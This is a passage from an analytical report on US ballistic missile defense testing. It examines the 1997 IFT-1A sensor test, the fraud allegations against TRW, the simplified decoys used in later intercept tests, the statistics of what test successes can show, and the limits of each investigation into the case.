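The lead disappears 10.2 seconds after the cut. Analysts who stopped at any of these three points would report a correct score without needing to alter a measurement. But someone who saw only the first score would not know that the lead was about to shrink.

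The actual test resembled the first two rows. After about 7 more seconds, the mock warhead was still in front, but a decoy was catching up. The scores are invented, so they can't show whether the test also resembled the third row.

Two Lincoln Laboratory members of POET argued that the late data didn't matter, because the software would have chosen its target before the disputed 11 seconds began. A kill vehicle does have to choose early enough to steer. In the example, if it chose at 17 seconds, it would target the mock warhead and the later scores would be irrelevant. But according to GAO, the contractors warned in a December 1997 briefing that if the decoy whose rank had risen in this test began to rise again in the next planned flight of Boeing's sensor, the software could select it as the target.

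### Changing the predictions after the flight

TRW responded to the rising decoy by changing the model that generated the reference data. With the new reference data, the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. The contractors disclosed this at the December briefing, while they were still testing the change.

Adjusting the reference data could have been ordinary engineering. The contractors also updated their predictions with the actual cloud cover that day and the noise that the sensor's temperature history would have produced. Cloud cover matters because objects in space reflect infrared radiation from the Earth. Godfrey considered it reasonable to improve the model with information from an experiment, as long as the contractors disclosed the changes and kept the model consistent. Godfrey found that they had done both.

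But the corrected predictions could only be tested on a new flight, and Boeing's sensor never had one. Boeing became the program's lead contractor in 1998 and chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. The Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's vehicle in mid-2000.

An investigator from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, also suspected that the contractors had moved the prediction ellipses to make the software look successful. The ellipses differed between the contractors' first analysis, their main report and its revised version.

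One change was that all the ellipses in the revised report were smaller than before by a factor of about 2.5, which the contractors blamed on a scaling error. Godfrey found this "demonstrably true", because the simulation results behind both sets were identical. A retired contractor scientist admitted making the mistake. The error did not affect the ranking, because the ellipses were only illustrations and the software worked directly from the averages and spreads.

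The earlier change is more troublesome, because several ellipses had moved or tilted as well as changed size. The contractors blamed a gap-filling software module, which replaced missing or noisy parts of a signal with expected values. They had used it in the simulations too, so its errors affected the predictions. The first set of simulations covered 47 seconds, including the early period when the targets were faint and the module had many gaps to fill. The second set covered only 23 seconds and had few gaps. The contractors told POET that they had also run the shorter simulations with the module switched off and got almost the same ellipses.

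Godfrey found this explanation mostly plausible, but couldn't see why the module would have tilted some of the ellipses in the direction it did. Confirming the explanation would have required repeating the simulations, which neither POET nor the Pentagon's investigation did.

### "Excellent" in August, the missing data in April

The contractors did not put the main limitations in writing until more than nine months after the flight. The following dates come from GAO.

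| Date | Document | What the contractors reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | Briefing charts | The sensor detected the objects, and the software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
| August 22, 1997 | Main test report | "Excellent" sensor performance, but also poor cooling, power-supply noise, many false alarms and data lost during the rocket's slow turns |
| December 11, 1997 | Briefing | A lower than expected probability of detection, inconsistent calibration, low confidence about two objects, a decoy's rising rank and the change to the reference-data model |
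| April 1, 1998 | Revised addendum | The use of selected signals and matching reference data, and the failure of the gap-filling module |

Readers of these documents could not have learned that TRW had used about a third of the signals until seven and a half months after the first claim of success. This was probably the most important limitation on the claim. The contractors disclosed it in the April addendum, which they wrote in response to questions from the Army's project office, its support contractor Nichols Research and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service. It is hard to know whether they would have disclosed the selection in writing if nobody had asked.

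Officials at the project office and Nichols told GAO that the contractors had explained everything orally in late August 1997, but neither the officials nor the contractors could document this. Ghoshroy doubted that the conversation had happened, partly because the dates suggested for it didn't fit other records. The project office's deputy manager said that the office had not told others in the Pentagon about these problems, because it was responsible for the Boeing contract.

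The main text of the August 22 report described the faults, but its summary called the sensor's performance "excellent", and the contractors also called the test a "success". When GAO asked why, Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data at such high temperatures. That may be fair praise for the hardware, but it does not mean that the sensor worked as planned. GAO concluded that the project office had enough information overall to understand the test, but that undefined words such as "excellent" made misunderstanding more likely. Ghoshroy called the test a failure.

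### Nira Schwartz and the Kalman filter

Nira Schwartz, the first person to accuse TRW of misrepresenting its software, joined the company as a senior engineer in September 1995. She helped evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, a planned addition to the discrimination software. In February 1996 she reported that it could not extract the necessary features from various objects that an enemy missile might release. TRW fired her the following month, more than a year before the flight, and she sued. The New York Times published her accusations in March 2000, as AFP's *Fired Engineer Says TRW Faked Anti-Missile Test Results* (2000) recounts.

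A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of something it can't measure directly. It uses the current estimate to predict the next measurement, compares the two and adjusts the estimate to reduce the error. In this case the aim was to describe how an object's brightness rises and falls as it wobbles. The version POET tested used this formula:

brightness = A + B cos(ωt + φ)

Here A is the average brightness, B the size of the flicker, ω its rate and φ its starting point in the cycle. Because the rate appears inside the cosine, the filter has to approximate, and the approximation works well only if the filter's estimates are already close to the truth. With a bad initial guess, the filter may settle on the wrong answer or never settle.

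Schwartz told CBS News that TRW had reported a 99.9 percent probability of picking out the warhead, and that her own tests showed only a tenth of that performance. However, the filter played no part in the result reported for IFT-1A, because TRW had removed it in October 1996, eight months before the flight. Company officials said that the kill vehicle's computer wasn't powerful enough to run the filter and that the basic software would do well enough without it.

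That reply doesn't settle whether Schwartz was right about the filter. In 1996 Nichols built its own version from incomplete documents and reached a similar conclusion, finding that the filter needed a great deal of advance knowledge about a signal, was sensitive to noise and was unlikely to improve the discrimination software. Two years later Nichols spoke to TRW's engineers and learned that their design cleaned up the signal with several preliminary filters instead of one. With this change, the filter performed well against simple threats, but the Nichols engineers told GAO they did not fully understand why the extra filters helped.

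POET made a quicker check, using one simulated object and one real object from IFT-1A. Its version of the filter extracted features from both, but also needed good starting information. Neither group measured whether the filter would have made the software more likely to choose the warhead, which was the subject of the 99.9 percent figure. The tests therefore support Schwartz's view that the filter was fragile, but they do not confirm her estimate of its performance or her charge that TRW lied about it.

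Schwartz later extended her accusations to the basic software and to the flight itself. She alleged that TRW had left out the last few seconds of the flight because the software chose a decoy then. Nichols found that the basic software met Boeing's requirement in 45 of 48 simulated cases, but these cases involved simple threats, and Nichols had given the software perfect reference data. Nichols told GAO that it had not simulated the number and type of decoys in IFT-1A, because they were harder than anything the contractors had to design for. The simulations therefore can't show whether her charge about the flight is true.

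### Postol's claims about the flight data

When Postol learned of Schwartz's claims, he did his own analysis, using a draft of POET's report from which an investigator had removed apparently secret information. He concluded that the flight data contained nothing that could reliably distinguish the mock warhead from the decoys, and that the contractors and the government had covered this up. He called it scientific fraud. Some of his arguments are much stronger than others.

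One dispute concerned an object missing from the data. Postol wrote that someone had removed the data on a partly inflated medium balloon, apparently because it looked more like a warhead than the mock warhead did. His *Collected and Annotated Defense Criminal Investigation Service Documents* presents this as a conclusion drawn from "decoding" a paragraph in an investigator's letter. Godfrey, who had access to the data files, found all the medium balloons in them. The missing object was a small decoy, too faint to track easily, and its predicted features were far from the warhead's. The contractors included it in the data for their revised report. Postol's suspicion made some sense, because a medium balloon was the decoy most likely to match the warhead's brightness, but the reply is convincing on this point.

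Postol also argued that none of the signals contained a regular oscillation. Discrimination by flicker depends on finding one, which should appear as a spike in a graph of the signal's strength at each frequency. He saw no spikes in POET's graphs. Godfrey replied that the warhead's signal contained a slow oscillation, but that the spike was hidden inside a much broader peak around zero frequency, and the censored graphs Postol had seen had no scales. This is plausible, because a recording of *T* seconds can't separate frequencies closer together than about 1/*T*. With 17 seconds of data the limit is about 0.06 cycles per second, so a ten-second wobble, at 0.1 cycles per second, would appear almost on top of the zero-frequency peak.

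The reply shows that Postol was wrong to say there was no oscillation, but not that the oscillation could identify a warhead. He had also pointed to Lincoln Laboratory data in which nearly all the objects that accompany a missile, including debris, fluctuated at roughly 0.5 to 5 cycles per second. If decoys and warheads oscillate at similar rates, detecting an oscillation doesn't help much in telling them apart. POET ranked the IFT-1A objects by brightness and the ratio between the two bands, not by oscillation.

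Postol's more important argument was about these two features. Brightness varies with viewing angle, and he thought the mock warhead had ranked first only because the contractors had picked a period when its orientation happened to favor it. He compared this to throwing dice repeatedly and keeping only the rolls that came up double ones.

The comparison is too harsh about the discarding of the early data, since the cooling problem was a reason to discard them regardless of which object ranked highest. It also leaves out the role of the reference data. TRW's software didn't simply choose the brightest object, and it could allow for changes in orientation that the engineers had predicted correctly. Postol's argument is therefore weaker as evidence of fraud in the test than as a warning about real attacks, in which the defense might not know enough beforehand to make such predictions. The 7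 usable seconds also give his argument some support, because the mock warhead's standing began to weaken during them.

He also objected that the analysis appeared to start again partway through. For about the first five seconds, the software gave a medium balloon and one of the replicas a higher probability of being the warhead than it gave the mock warhead. Then the probabilities changed abruptly and the mock warhead moved into first place. Postol and the criminal investigator believed that someone had restarted the calculation to get a better answer. POET said that a second feature had just become available, and Godfrey checked the data and agreed. Postol's own note on the graph marks the moment when the analysis went from one feature to two, so the disagreement was about whether that switch was legitimate. A delay in calculating the second feature could innocently explain the change. Even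 so, the episode shows how poorly brightness alone identified the mock warhead, and how much the result depended on the ratio, the feature most exposed to a calibration fault in one band.

### The calculation nobody has repeated

No published review has started from the raw detector data, tracked the objects again, built new reference data and run the ranking on the whole usable period. POET began with signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, and based its reference data on 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. GAO did not have the engineers or computers to repeat the analysis and said it could not vouch for TRW's claim. The Air Force scientists who helped Godfrey did look at the raw data, but only to judge their quality and check when objects left the sensor's view.

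A full repeat would show whether the mock warhead kept its lead in the disputed seconds, and whether the ellipses moved for the reason TRW gave. It may still be possible, because the raw data and simulation results had survived on computer disks when Godfrey reported in 2007. Anyone attempting it would need access to those disks and would have to find or rebuild the model TRW used to generate its reference data.

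## Hard decoys left out of the intercept tests

Boeing's sensor never flew again after IFT-1A, but the national missile defense program went on to attempt real intercepts, beginning with Integrated Flight Test 3 (IFT-3) in October 1999. Critics complain that the choice of targets made the hits a poor guide to a real attack, though they have rarely disputed which tests hit and which missed. A program can mislead in this way even if it reports every result truthfully. If all its decoys look quite unlike a warhead, its success rate applies only to decoys of that kind, and it would be a mistake to take that rate as the chance of stopping an attack.

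### From nine objects to two

The program originally planned to release the same nine objects as in IFT-1A in each of its first two intercept tests, but according to GAO, it released two.

| Object | Planned for each test | Flown in each test |
|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 |
| Medium balloons | 2 | 0 |
| Small balloons | 2 | 0 |
| Medium rigid replicas of the warhead | 2 | 0 |
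| Small replica of the warhead | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 2 |

The count leaves out the rocket stage that released the objects. IFT-5, in July 2000, used the same two objects.

The reduction followed advice from the Welch Panel, which had warned of a "rush to failure". Several American programs had repeatedly failed to hit targets by collision. In early 1998 the panel recommended that the national program prove it could reliably hit a simple target before adding decoys. It repeated the advice in November 1999, a month after IFT-3 had succeeded. The director of the Pentagon's missile defense organization told Congress that the panel had wanted no decoys in the first tests, but that the organization had kept one as a limited test of discrimination.

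People inside the program disagreed about the cut. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle flew in these tests, wanted to keep all nine objects. It was confident it could find the warhead among them, and it thought changing the set would be riskier because the software would have to be revised. One senior official also objected, saying the system needed a more complete test.

Boeing and other officials wanted fewer objects. In December 1997, Boeing and TRW had recommended four objects for IFT-3, namely the mock warhead, the large balloon and the two small ones. One official told GAO that the office wasn't concerned about discrimination at that time because the countries it was preparing for could develop only simple targets. The program manager settled on the large balloon as the only decoy.

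Boeing and TRW worried that the decoys would not work as planned. The medium balloons had been in storage for some time and had failed to deploy properly in several tests, including IFT-1A. The medium replicas were the easiest objects to release incorrectly. Each extra object also increased the chance of a mismatch with the reference data. These were good reasons to leave decoys out of a first attempt, but they also show how much the software depended on decoys behaving as the engineers expected. In the same month, the two companies briefed the project office about the decoy whose rank had risen late in IFT-1A. That gave them another possible reason to want fewer objects, though GAO doesn't list it among the reasons in the companies' study.

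GAO's account doesn't support Postol's allegation that the program office cut the decoys to hide the sensor's weaknesses, since an independent panel had recommended an even deeper cut. Some officials may have welcomed the advice for other reasons, but GAO reports no evidence of it. However, keeping one conspicuous balloon let people credit the system with picking out the warhead as well as steering into it. A hit without any decoys would plainly have been a test of steering alone.

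### What the beacon on the target supplied

The mock warhead in the early intercept tests carried two devices that revealed its position, a GPS receiver and a radar beacon. According to *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* (Gronlund, Wright and Young, 2001), the GPS receiver was the main source of tracking data in IFT-3 and IFT-4, and the beacon was the main source in IFT-5 and IFT-6.

In IFT-6, in July 2001, a radar in Hawaii followed the beacon and sent the warhead's position to Kwajalein about 12 minutes after the target's launch. Computers there predicted the warhead's path and calculated when and where to send the interceptor. A more precise radar at Kwajalein used the same data to direct its search and picked up the warhead 18 and a half minutes after the target's launch. The interceptor took off three minutes later. The kill vehicle separated from it, received two updates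 by radio, and detected the objects with its own infrared sensor 94 seconds before impact.

The beacon told the defense which object to aim at before the interceptor left the ground. The kill vehicle did not home on the beacon, whereas the unnamed officials had alleged that the interceptor in the 1984 test did. The predicted intercept point was apparently within 400 meters of the actual one, although the objects were kilometers apart. The interceptor could therefore head almost straight for the warhead, and the kill vehicle needed little steering. If the defense had known only the position of the whole group, which could be tens of kilometers across, the kill vehicle might have had to move much farther.

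Program officials said they needed the beacon because no suitable radar was in the right place to track the warhead early in its flight. The early-warning radar in California could apparently report only the group of objects, while the battle management software could handle only single objects. Officials expected to stop using the beacon in about a year, once they had improved the software. They also wanted a backup in case a radar failed and an accurate record of the warhead's path for later analysis.

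This explanation is mostly convincing, but Gronlund and colleagues noticed a gap in it. The Kwajalein radar had been tracking the warhead for three minutes when the interceptor took off, so the program could perhaps have used that radar's data instead. They suggested that the launch plan might have needed more notice or that the program might not yet have trusted the radar, but they couldn't tell which.

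### Other help for the kill vehicle

The program also gave the kill vehicle data in advance on what each object would look like. During IFT-5, a television crew was filming the organization's director, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, when he learned that the decoy balloon hadn't deployed properly. Kadish said the decoy would not look as expected and that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster, so nobody found out how serious the problem was.

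In IFT-3 the balloon may even have helped the kill vehicle find the warhead. A faulty instrument left the kill vehicle unable to tell which way it was pointing, and at first it couldn't find the objects. It found the bright balloon and began homing on it, and then the warhead came into view nearby. But the Pentagon's test office judged that without the balloon, the kill vehicle would probably have found the rocket stage and then the warhead.

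The first four intercept tests used the same trajectories and planned intercept point, and took place at about the same time of day, with the Sun behind the kill vehicle. In IFT-6, and probably in the others, the rocket stage released the objects so that they lined up as seen from the kill vehicle. The objects were up to 7 kilometers apart but appeared to be about 1 kilometer apart. A sensor with a one-degree field of view could therefore keep them all in sight until about 8 seconds before impact. With a less convenient arrangement, it would have lost that view about 70 seconds before impact, according to *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019).

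The kill vehicle and its target approached each other at 7.4 kilometers per second, while an operational system would face nearly twice that speed and have about half the time for homing. The planned booster was late, so the program was using a slower substitute. Gronlund and colleagues accepted that early tests have to be somewhat artificial, but they objected to the low speed and the very accurate tracking data because both made hit-to-kill easier, and hit-to-kill was what the tests were supposed to prove.

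### Twenty intercept tests

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the system, published Wright's 2019 analysis, which lists the decoys in each of the first 18 intercept tests. The table below adds the two tests since then.

| Tests | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFT-3 to IFT-5 (1999–2000) | One 2.2-meter balloon, about six times as bright as the warhead | One hit, two failures |
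| IFT-6 and IFT-7 (2001) | One 1.7-meter balloon, more than three times as bright | Two hits |
| IFT-8 and IFT-9 (2002) | The 1.7-meter balloon and two 0.6-meter balloons, a third to half as bright as the warhead | Two hits |
| IFT-10, IFT-13C and IFT-14 (2002–2005) | Irrelevant, because the interceptors failed early | Three failures |
| FTG-02 and FTG-03A (2006–2007) | None | One glancing blow, one hit |
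| FTG-05 (2008) | Planned, but they did not deploy | One hit |
| FTG-06, FTG-06A and FTG-07 (2010–2013) | Planned, details not public | Three failures |
| FTG-06B (2014) | Apparently two | One hit |
| FTG-15 (2017) | Apparently one, much dimmer than the warhead | One hit |
| FTG-11 (2019) | Not public | One hit |
| FTG-12 (2023) | Countermeasures of an undisclosed type | One hit |

The Missile Defense Agency counts 12 successes in 20 tests, including the glancing blow in 2006. Wright counts 11, leaving out that test because the warhead survived.

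The balloon sizes show how easy the task was. If balloons have the same coating and temperature, their brightness grows with the square of their diameter. Since the 2.2-meter balloon was six times as bright as the warhead, the 1.7-meter balloon should have been about 3.6 times as bright as the warhead, and the 0.6-meter balloons about 0.45 times as bright. A balloon about 0.9 meters across would have matched the warhead, but none of the balloons with published sizes were close to that.

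A test using a balloon as bright as the warhead would have shown whether the software could still identify the balloon from the ratio between infrared bands. The program had medium balloons of roughly that brightness in 1997, and it had good reason to stop using them because they were unreliable. But that doesn't explain why it chose a balloon that was still easy to recognize when it introduced a more reliable one in 2001.

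Wright writes that the 1997 and 1998 sensor flights showed that the kill vehicle couldn't distinguish some of the objects from the warhead, and that later tests left those objects out. GAO's table agrees with the second claim. The first is disputed, at least for IFT-1A, because TRW's software ranked the mock warhead first and POET got essentially the same result from the processed data.

The table also shows that after IFT-9 in October 2002, the system didn't hit another warhead with a decoy present until June 2014. The Pentagon had interceptors in silos for most of those years. The agency's own report to Congress put the difficulty of discrimination near the minimum even in the 2014 test.

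The warhead in the 2017 test spun steadily, so its signal didn't fluctuate. A tumbling warhead would be harder to hit, and an attacker could make one tumble on purpose, with some loss of accuracy. The program planned several tests against a tumbling warhead for 2001 and 2002 but, according to Wright, had still not conducted one by 2019.

### The record since 2017

The most recent tests have demonstrated new capabilities. DOT&E reports that the 2017 test was the first to hit an ICBM-class target. DOT&E's *FY19 Ballistic Missile Defense Systems* describes the system's first operational flight test, in March 2019, which used two interceptors against one ICBM target. The first interceptor hit the target, and the second hit another object designated under the firing procedure.

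The December 2023 test showed that an upgraded interceptor could fly with only two of its three stages, which lets it engage a missile sooner. The target, an intermediate-range missile, carried countermeasures, but their type is unknown, according to TWZ's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*. As of December 2026, that test is the latest publicly known intercept test of the ground-based system. In June 2025 a new radar tracked a real target resembling an ICBM, but the intercept was simulated, according to DOT&E.

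No public evidence shows that the system has hit a warhead accompanied by decoys built to resemble it. The agency now classifies many details, so a harder test may have taken place without outsiders knowing. But DOT&E, which has access to classified results, has said in much the same terms since 2017 that the system has demonstrated it can stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". That assessment is more favorable than Wright's view that the tests haven't demonstrated success under realistic conditions, but it doesn't cover sophisticated decoys.

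GAO has found problems with the amount of testing as well as its realism. Its report on fiscal 2018 described the ground-based system's tests as having "less than 50 percent operational realism", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*. In 2023 GAO reported that the Missile Defense Agency had again failed to complete its planned tests for the year.

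The same concern now applies to the replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, which is meant to stop more complex attacks. In 2024 GAO found that the agency was testing it with simulations that didn't fully represent how it would be used. The Pentagon planned to start fielding it in 2028 and to overlap design with production, and GAO warned that a major design problem could disrupt that plan. The Pentagon agreed with only one of GAO's five recommendations. Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that by August 2026 problems with a motor had delayed the interceptor by 18 months and it was still awaiting a design review.

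The Pentagon has also begun testing Golden Dome, a planned missile defense shield that will include parts of the existing system. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons. That is a reasonable place to start, but success in those tests would be no evidence that the shield can handle decoys.

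### What ten successes out of ten can show

Suppose a kill vehicle faces an easy decoy in ten independent trials and hits the warhead every time. If *p* is its true failure rate, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence is the one at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

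Ten successes in ten tests still leave a failure rate of up to about 26 percent possible. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 straight successes. At $200 million to $300 million each, those tests would cost about $12 billion to $18 billion, which helps explain why the agency relies so much on simulation.

The ten trials provide no direct information about a decoy that nobody has flown, so the interceptor's failure rate against it could be anything from zero to 100 percent. If half of all attacks used such a decoy and half used the easy one, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.63, or 63 percent. Another thousand successes against the easy decoy would lower that limit only to about 50 percent.

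Simulations and laboratory measurements can narrow the range of signatures an untested decoy might have, but only if their predictions are accurate. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably do look different in the infrared, but that there may not yet be a way to predict the differences.

In the actual program, interceptors hit the warhead in seven tests up to 2017 with at least one decoy present, and none of the failures Wright describes came from an interceptor choosing a decoy. Treating those seven tests as independent trials of discrimination gives an upper limit of about 35 percent on the rate of discrimination failure. That figure is optimistic because several of the tests were near repeats and would have missed any weakness that appears only at another time of day or from another angle. The figure also applies only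 to decoys like the ones flown.

### Simple tests and large claims

The early failures support the Welch Panel's advice. In IFT-4 the kill vehicle missed because a blocked cooling line disabled its infrared sensors, and in IFT-5 it never separated from its booster. The engineers would have learned nothing from hard decoys in IFT-5 and very little in IFT-4. Hard decoys could also have made a miss harder to diagnose, since a kill vehicle may miss because it steers badly or because it chose the wrong object. The program was also open about its approach. Major General Willie Nance, who ran it, said in August 2001 that "these are not stressing discrimination tests".

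But the panel's argument is about the order of testing, so it doesn't justify leaving out hard decoys indefinitely. A natural time to introduce them would have been after the system hit its target in four consecutive tests in 2001 and 2002. Instead, after several failures, the program flew its next two successful interceptors against targets with no decoys, because the tests used a new flight path. The program could also have tested discrimination without risking a miss by flying hard decoys past a sensor and not attempting an intercept, as it did in 1997 and 1998.

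Supporters soon drew larger conclusions from the simple tests. After the hit in July 2001, Senator Trent Lott said that the system "does work". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the test undeniable evidence that missile defense was technologically possible. The hit showed that one object could collide with another in space, but countries with missiles would probably also use decoys.

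Kadish made a statistical version of the argument to Congress in June 2002, saying that interceptors had hit in 22 of the 25 tests of various systems that reached the final homing phase, or 88 percent. Lewis and Gronlund (2002), in *An Assessment of the Missile Defense Agency's "Endgame Success" Argument*, found six more failures in that phase, which lowered the rate to 71 percent. Thirteen of the 25 tests were of Patriot interceptors and their predecessors, which work inside the atmosphere and home by radar. Without that family, the rate was 61 percent, and it fell to 11 hits in 27 tests when the midcourse tests that failed before the final phase were included.

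Their most telling point was that every failure came from a malfunction or a quality-control error. Without those, the success rate would have been 100 percent, because the testers had designed every test to be achievable. The figures therefore measured how reliably the equipment worked on an achievable task. One of the hits Kadish counted came from the Homing Overlay Experiment, which used a heated target.

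The Bush administration decided to deploy the ground-based system in December 2002, after five hits in eight intercept tests. No interceptor flew in its operational configuration until December 2005, more than a year after the first one had entered service, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *GMD Flight Tests of Operationally-Configured Interceptors (May 9, 2012)* (2012). The tests couldn't show how well the system would work against an enemy's decoys, though a government might reasonably want an unproven defense in an emergency if the alternative is none.

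In 2021, the Missile Defense Agency was still combining results from different systems. It reported 92 successes in 112 intercept attempts since 2001, or 82 percent, and said that testing had given it confidence in its defenses against short-, medium- and long-range missiles. That total included Patriot, which intercepts missiles low in the atmosphere, after air resistance has stripped away the light decoys. The ground-based system had by then hit its target in 11 of 19 attempts since 1999, or 58 percent, even with the glancing blow counted as a hit.

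## What each investigation of the 1997 test could check

The main result of IFT-1A, that TRW's software had picked out the mock warhead, came from calculations the contractors made on the ground after the flight. The test involved no collision, so outsiders could not judge it by whether an interceptor hit its target, which they can usually find out. They had to trust the calculations or find someone who could check them. Between 1996 and 2007, eight organizations or panels looked into TRW's software or its reports on the flight.

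The independence of such a review depends on who chose the reviewers, whether they had the raw data, and whether they could rerun the analysis. A program that picks its own reviewers may pick friendly ones, even unintentionally. The raw data are the readings from the sensor's detectors before Boeing and TRW processed them. Reviewers who start from processed signals can catch mistakes in the last steps of an analysis but not in the first ones. Rerunning the analysis required a working copy of the software, the reference data, and engineers with time to do the work. Reviewers who can't rerun it have to judge whether the contractor's explanations sound reasonable.

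No review of IFT-1A did well on all three counts. The reviewers with the best technical access mostly worked for the program, while outside reviewers lacked the means to repeat the analysis. A review with these weaknesses can still be right, but its conclusion is weaker evidence.

### The lawsuit behind the reviews

Nira Schwartz, the engineer TRW fired in March 1996, sued the company the following month. Godfrey's summary dates the suit to 1997, but GAO's date of April 1996 must be right, because the suit prompted a criminal investigation that began in June 1996. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over a fraudulent claim for payment and keep a share of any money recovered. Her first complaint concerned the Kalman filter, and she later added TRW's reports on IFT-1A.

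The Justice Department reviews every suit of this kind and decides whether to take over the prosecution. Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of such cases succeed without the department. Justice asked the Defense Criminal Investigative Service to examine Schwartz's allegations, and two technical studies followed. In March 1999 the department declined to join the suit.

Schwartz continued without it until 2003, when the court dismissed her suit. Godfrey reports that the court did so partly because the Pentagon had invoked the "military and state secrets privilege" and refused to hand over classified documents. Without them, the court could not compare her allegations with the full record.

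By then Postol had taken up the case. The White House acknowledged his letter of May 2000, after officials had written classified rebuttals, but apparently did nothing more. He then turned to Congress, where 53 members asked the FBI in June 2000 to investigate. Senator Charles Grassley and Representatives Howard Berman and Edward Markey took the case to GAO. Grassley and Berman had a particular interest because they were the main sponsors of the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act. In 2001 Postol also pressed his own university, MIT, to act because it manages Lincoln Laboratory, where two of the POET scientists worked.

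Some critics wondered why he cared about a contractor that had already lost the competition to build the kill vehicle. In January 2003, Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* reported his answer that the case offered a rare chance to see whether the system could work. That is fair with respect to the physics, since any infrared kill vehicle has to tell similar objects apart, but a fault in TRW's software would be little evidence of one in Raytheon's.

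The table sets out the eight reviews, using the accounts that GAO and Godfrey give of them.

| Review | Dates | Data used | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army project office | From 1997 | Contractors' reports and meetings | The problems did not undermine the test's success | Left the technical analysis to TRW |
| Nichols Research | 1996–1998 | TRW's software and 48 simulated cases | The software met its requirement in 45 cases | Did not run the IFT-1A data |
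| POET | 1998–January 1999 | Signals processed by Boeing and TRW; 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations | Essentially the same result as TRW's | Had no raw data and ran no simulations of its own |
| Defense Criminal Investigative Service | June 1996–August 1999 | Contractors' reports, the Nichols and POET studies, advice from Schwartz | No criminal charges | Main technical adviser had a stake in the case |
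| FBI | 2000–2001 | No new technical analysis reported | No criminal fraud; claim of altered data unfounded | Left the scientific dispute open |
| GAO | August 2000–February 2002 | Documents, interviews, an outside study of the sensor | The contractors disclosed the key results and limitations | Did not rerun the software |
| MIT inquiry | March–October 2002 | The classified POET report and interviews | Six open issues that called for an investigation | Could not settle the issues |
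| Godfrey | January 2006–January 2007 | Raw data, over 160 documents, 49 interviews | No research misconduct by POET or laboratory managers | Did not rerun TRW's simulations |

### "Insight" in place of oversight

The Army project office that ran the Boeing contract should have made the first check. Its deputy manager told GAO that the office relied more on "insight" into the contractors' work than on oversight of it. The office's one engineer on site at Boeing could report problems but had no authority to give technical direction. Nichols Research, the office's support contractor, attended meetings, read test reports and suggested questions.

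Boeing was responsible for overseeing TRW, but its officials said they only had to confirm that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable. Boeing and the project office both trusted TRW's expertise in telling warheads from decoys. So when TRW reported that its software had found the mock warhead, nobody above it had the job of repeating the calculation.

The office kept its distance because Boeing and Raytheon were still competing for the kill vehicle contract, and officials didn't want to help one company more than the other. In 1996 they kept Nichols from talking to TRW's engineers about the Kalman filter, to protect the companies' trade secrets. These limits made the competition fairer, but they also made it harder to check TRW's work.

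Nichols depended financially on the office whose program was in question, but it had better technical access than almost anyone else. It installed TRW's software on its own computer, and its engineers read the code line by line. They ran 13 cases that TRW had supplied and got much the same results as TRW, then added 35 cases of their own.

Nichols also had the raw target signals from IFT-1A and planned to run them through the software. Nichols engineers told GAO they could do this within two weeks of receiving some missing information. They never ran the signals, and Nichols officials blamed limited resources.

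Subrata Ghoshroy, the GAO analyst, later said that he had asked for Nichols to finish the job and that the project office's deputy manager had refused. Ghoshroy recalled an estimate of no more than $50,000, which, if correct, was a tiny fraction of the price of a flight test. The check might not have satisfied the critics, because the lead criminal investigator already doubted that Nichols could be objective. Still, it was the most useful check anyone proposed, and it would have shown whether TRW's software gave the same answer when someone else ran it starting from the raw signals.

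### A second opinion built on the contractors' data

Because of the investigator's doubts about Nichols, the missile defense program office ordered another study in 1998 from POET, a pool of advisers that the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had set up ten years earlier. POET's director picked three federally funded research centers, which supplied five scientists: two from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation. The program office chose POET, set the questions and wanted answers within two months, but it didn't choose the individual scientists.

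Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO they considered the team "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. They recommended mixing supporters and critics on such a panel. The program official who had requested the study replied that he wanted people who already understood discrimination in space and could work quickly. Officials of both organizations accepted that a mixed panel would probably have taken longer. The study was planned for two months but took about eight, partly because the criminal investigators kept raising new questions.

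None of this shows that the five scientists slanted their conclusions. Justice Department officials saw no reason to doubt their objectivity, and the Lincoln Laboratory staff whom Godfrey interviewed, including two of the five, all denied that anyone had pressed for a particular answer. Ghoshroy raised a more specific concern, that TRW had built its software on concepts from years of research at Lincoln Laboratory. If so, those two scientists were judging software based on their own laboratory's work.

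The study's data were a bigger problem than its membership. POET wrote its own version of the critical parts of TRW's software, but ran it on the same processed third of the signals that TRW had used, with reference data from TRW's simulations. POET's ranking matched TRW's, which showed that TRW had done the last part of the calculation correctly. The match couldn't show whether Boeing had tracked the objects properly, whether the other two-thirds of the signals would have changed the ranking, or whether TRW's simulations described the objects well.

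Using only 200 of the 1,000 simulations mattered less than it might seem. TRW's engineers told GAO that it lowered confidence in the reference data from 98 percent to about 96 percent. Ordinary statistics point the same way, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Take the invented example from the account of TRW's software, in which the mock warhead's brightness ratio averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a balloon's averages 1.5:

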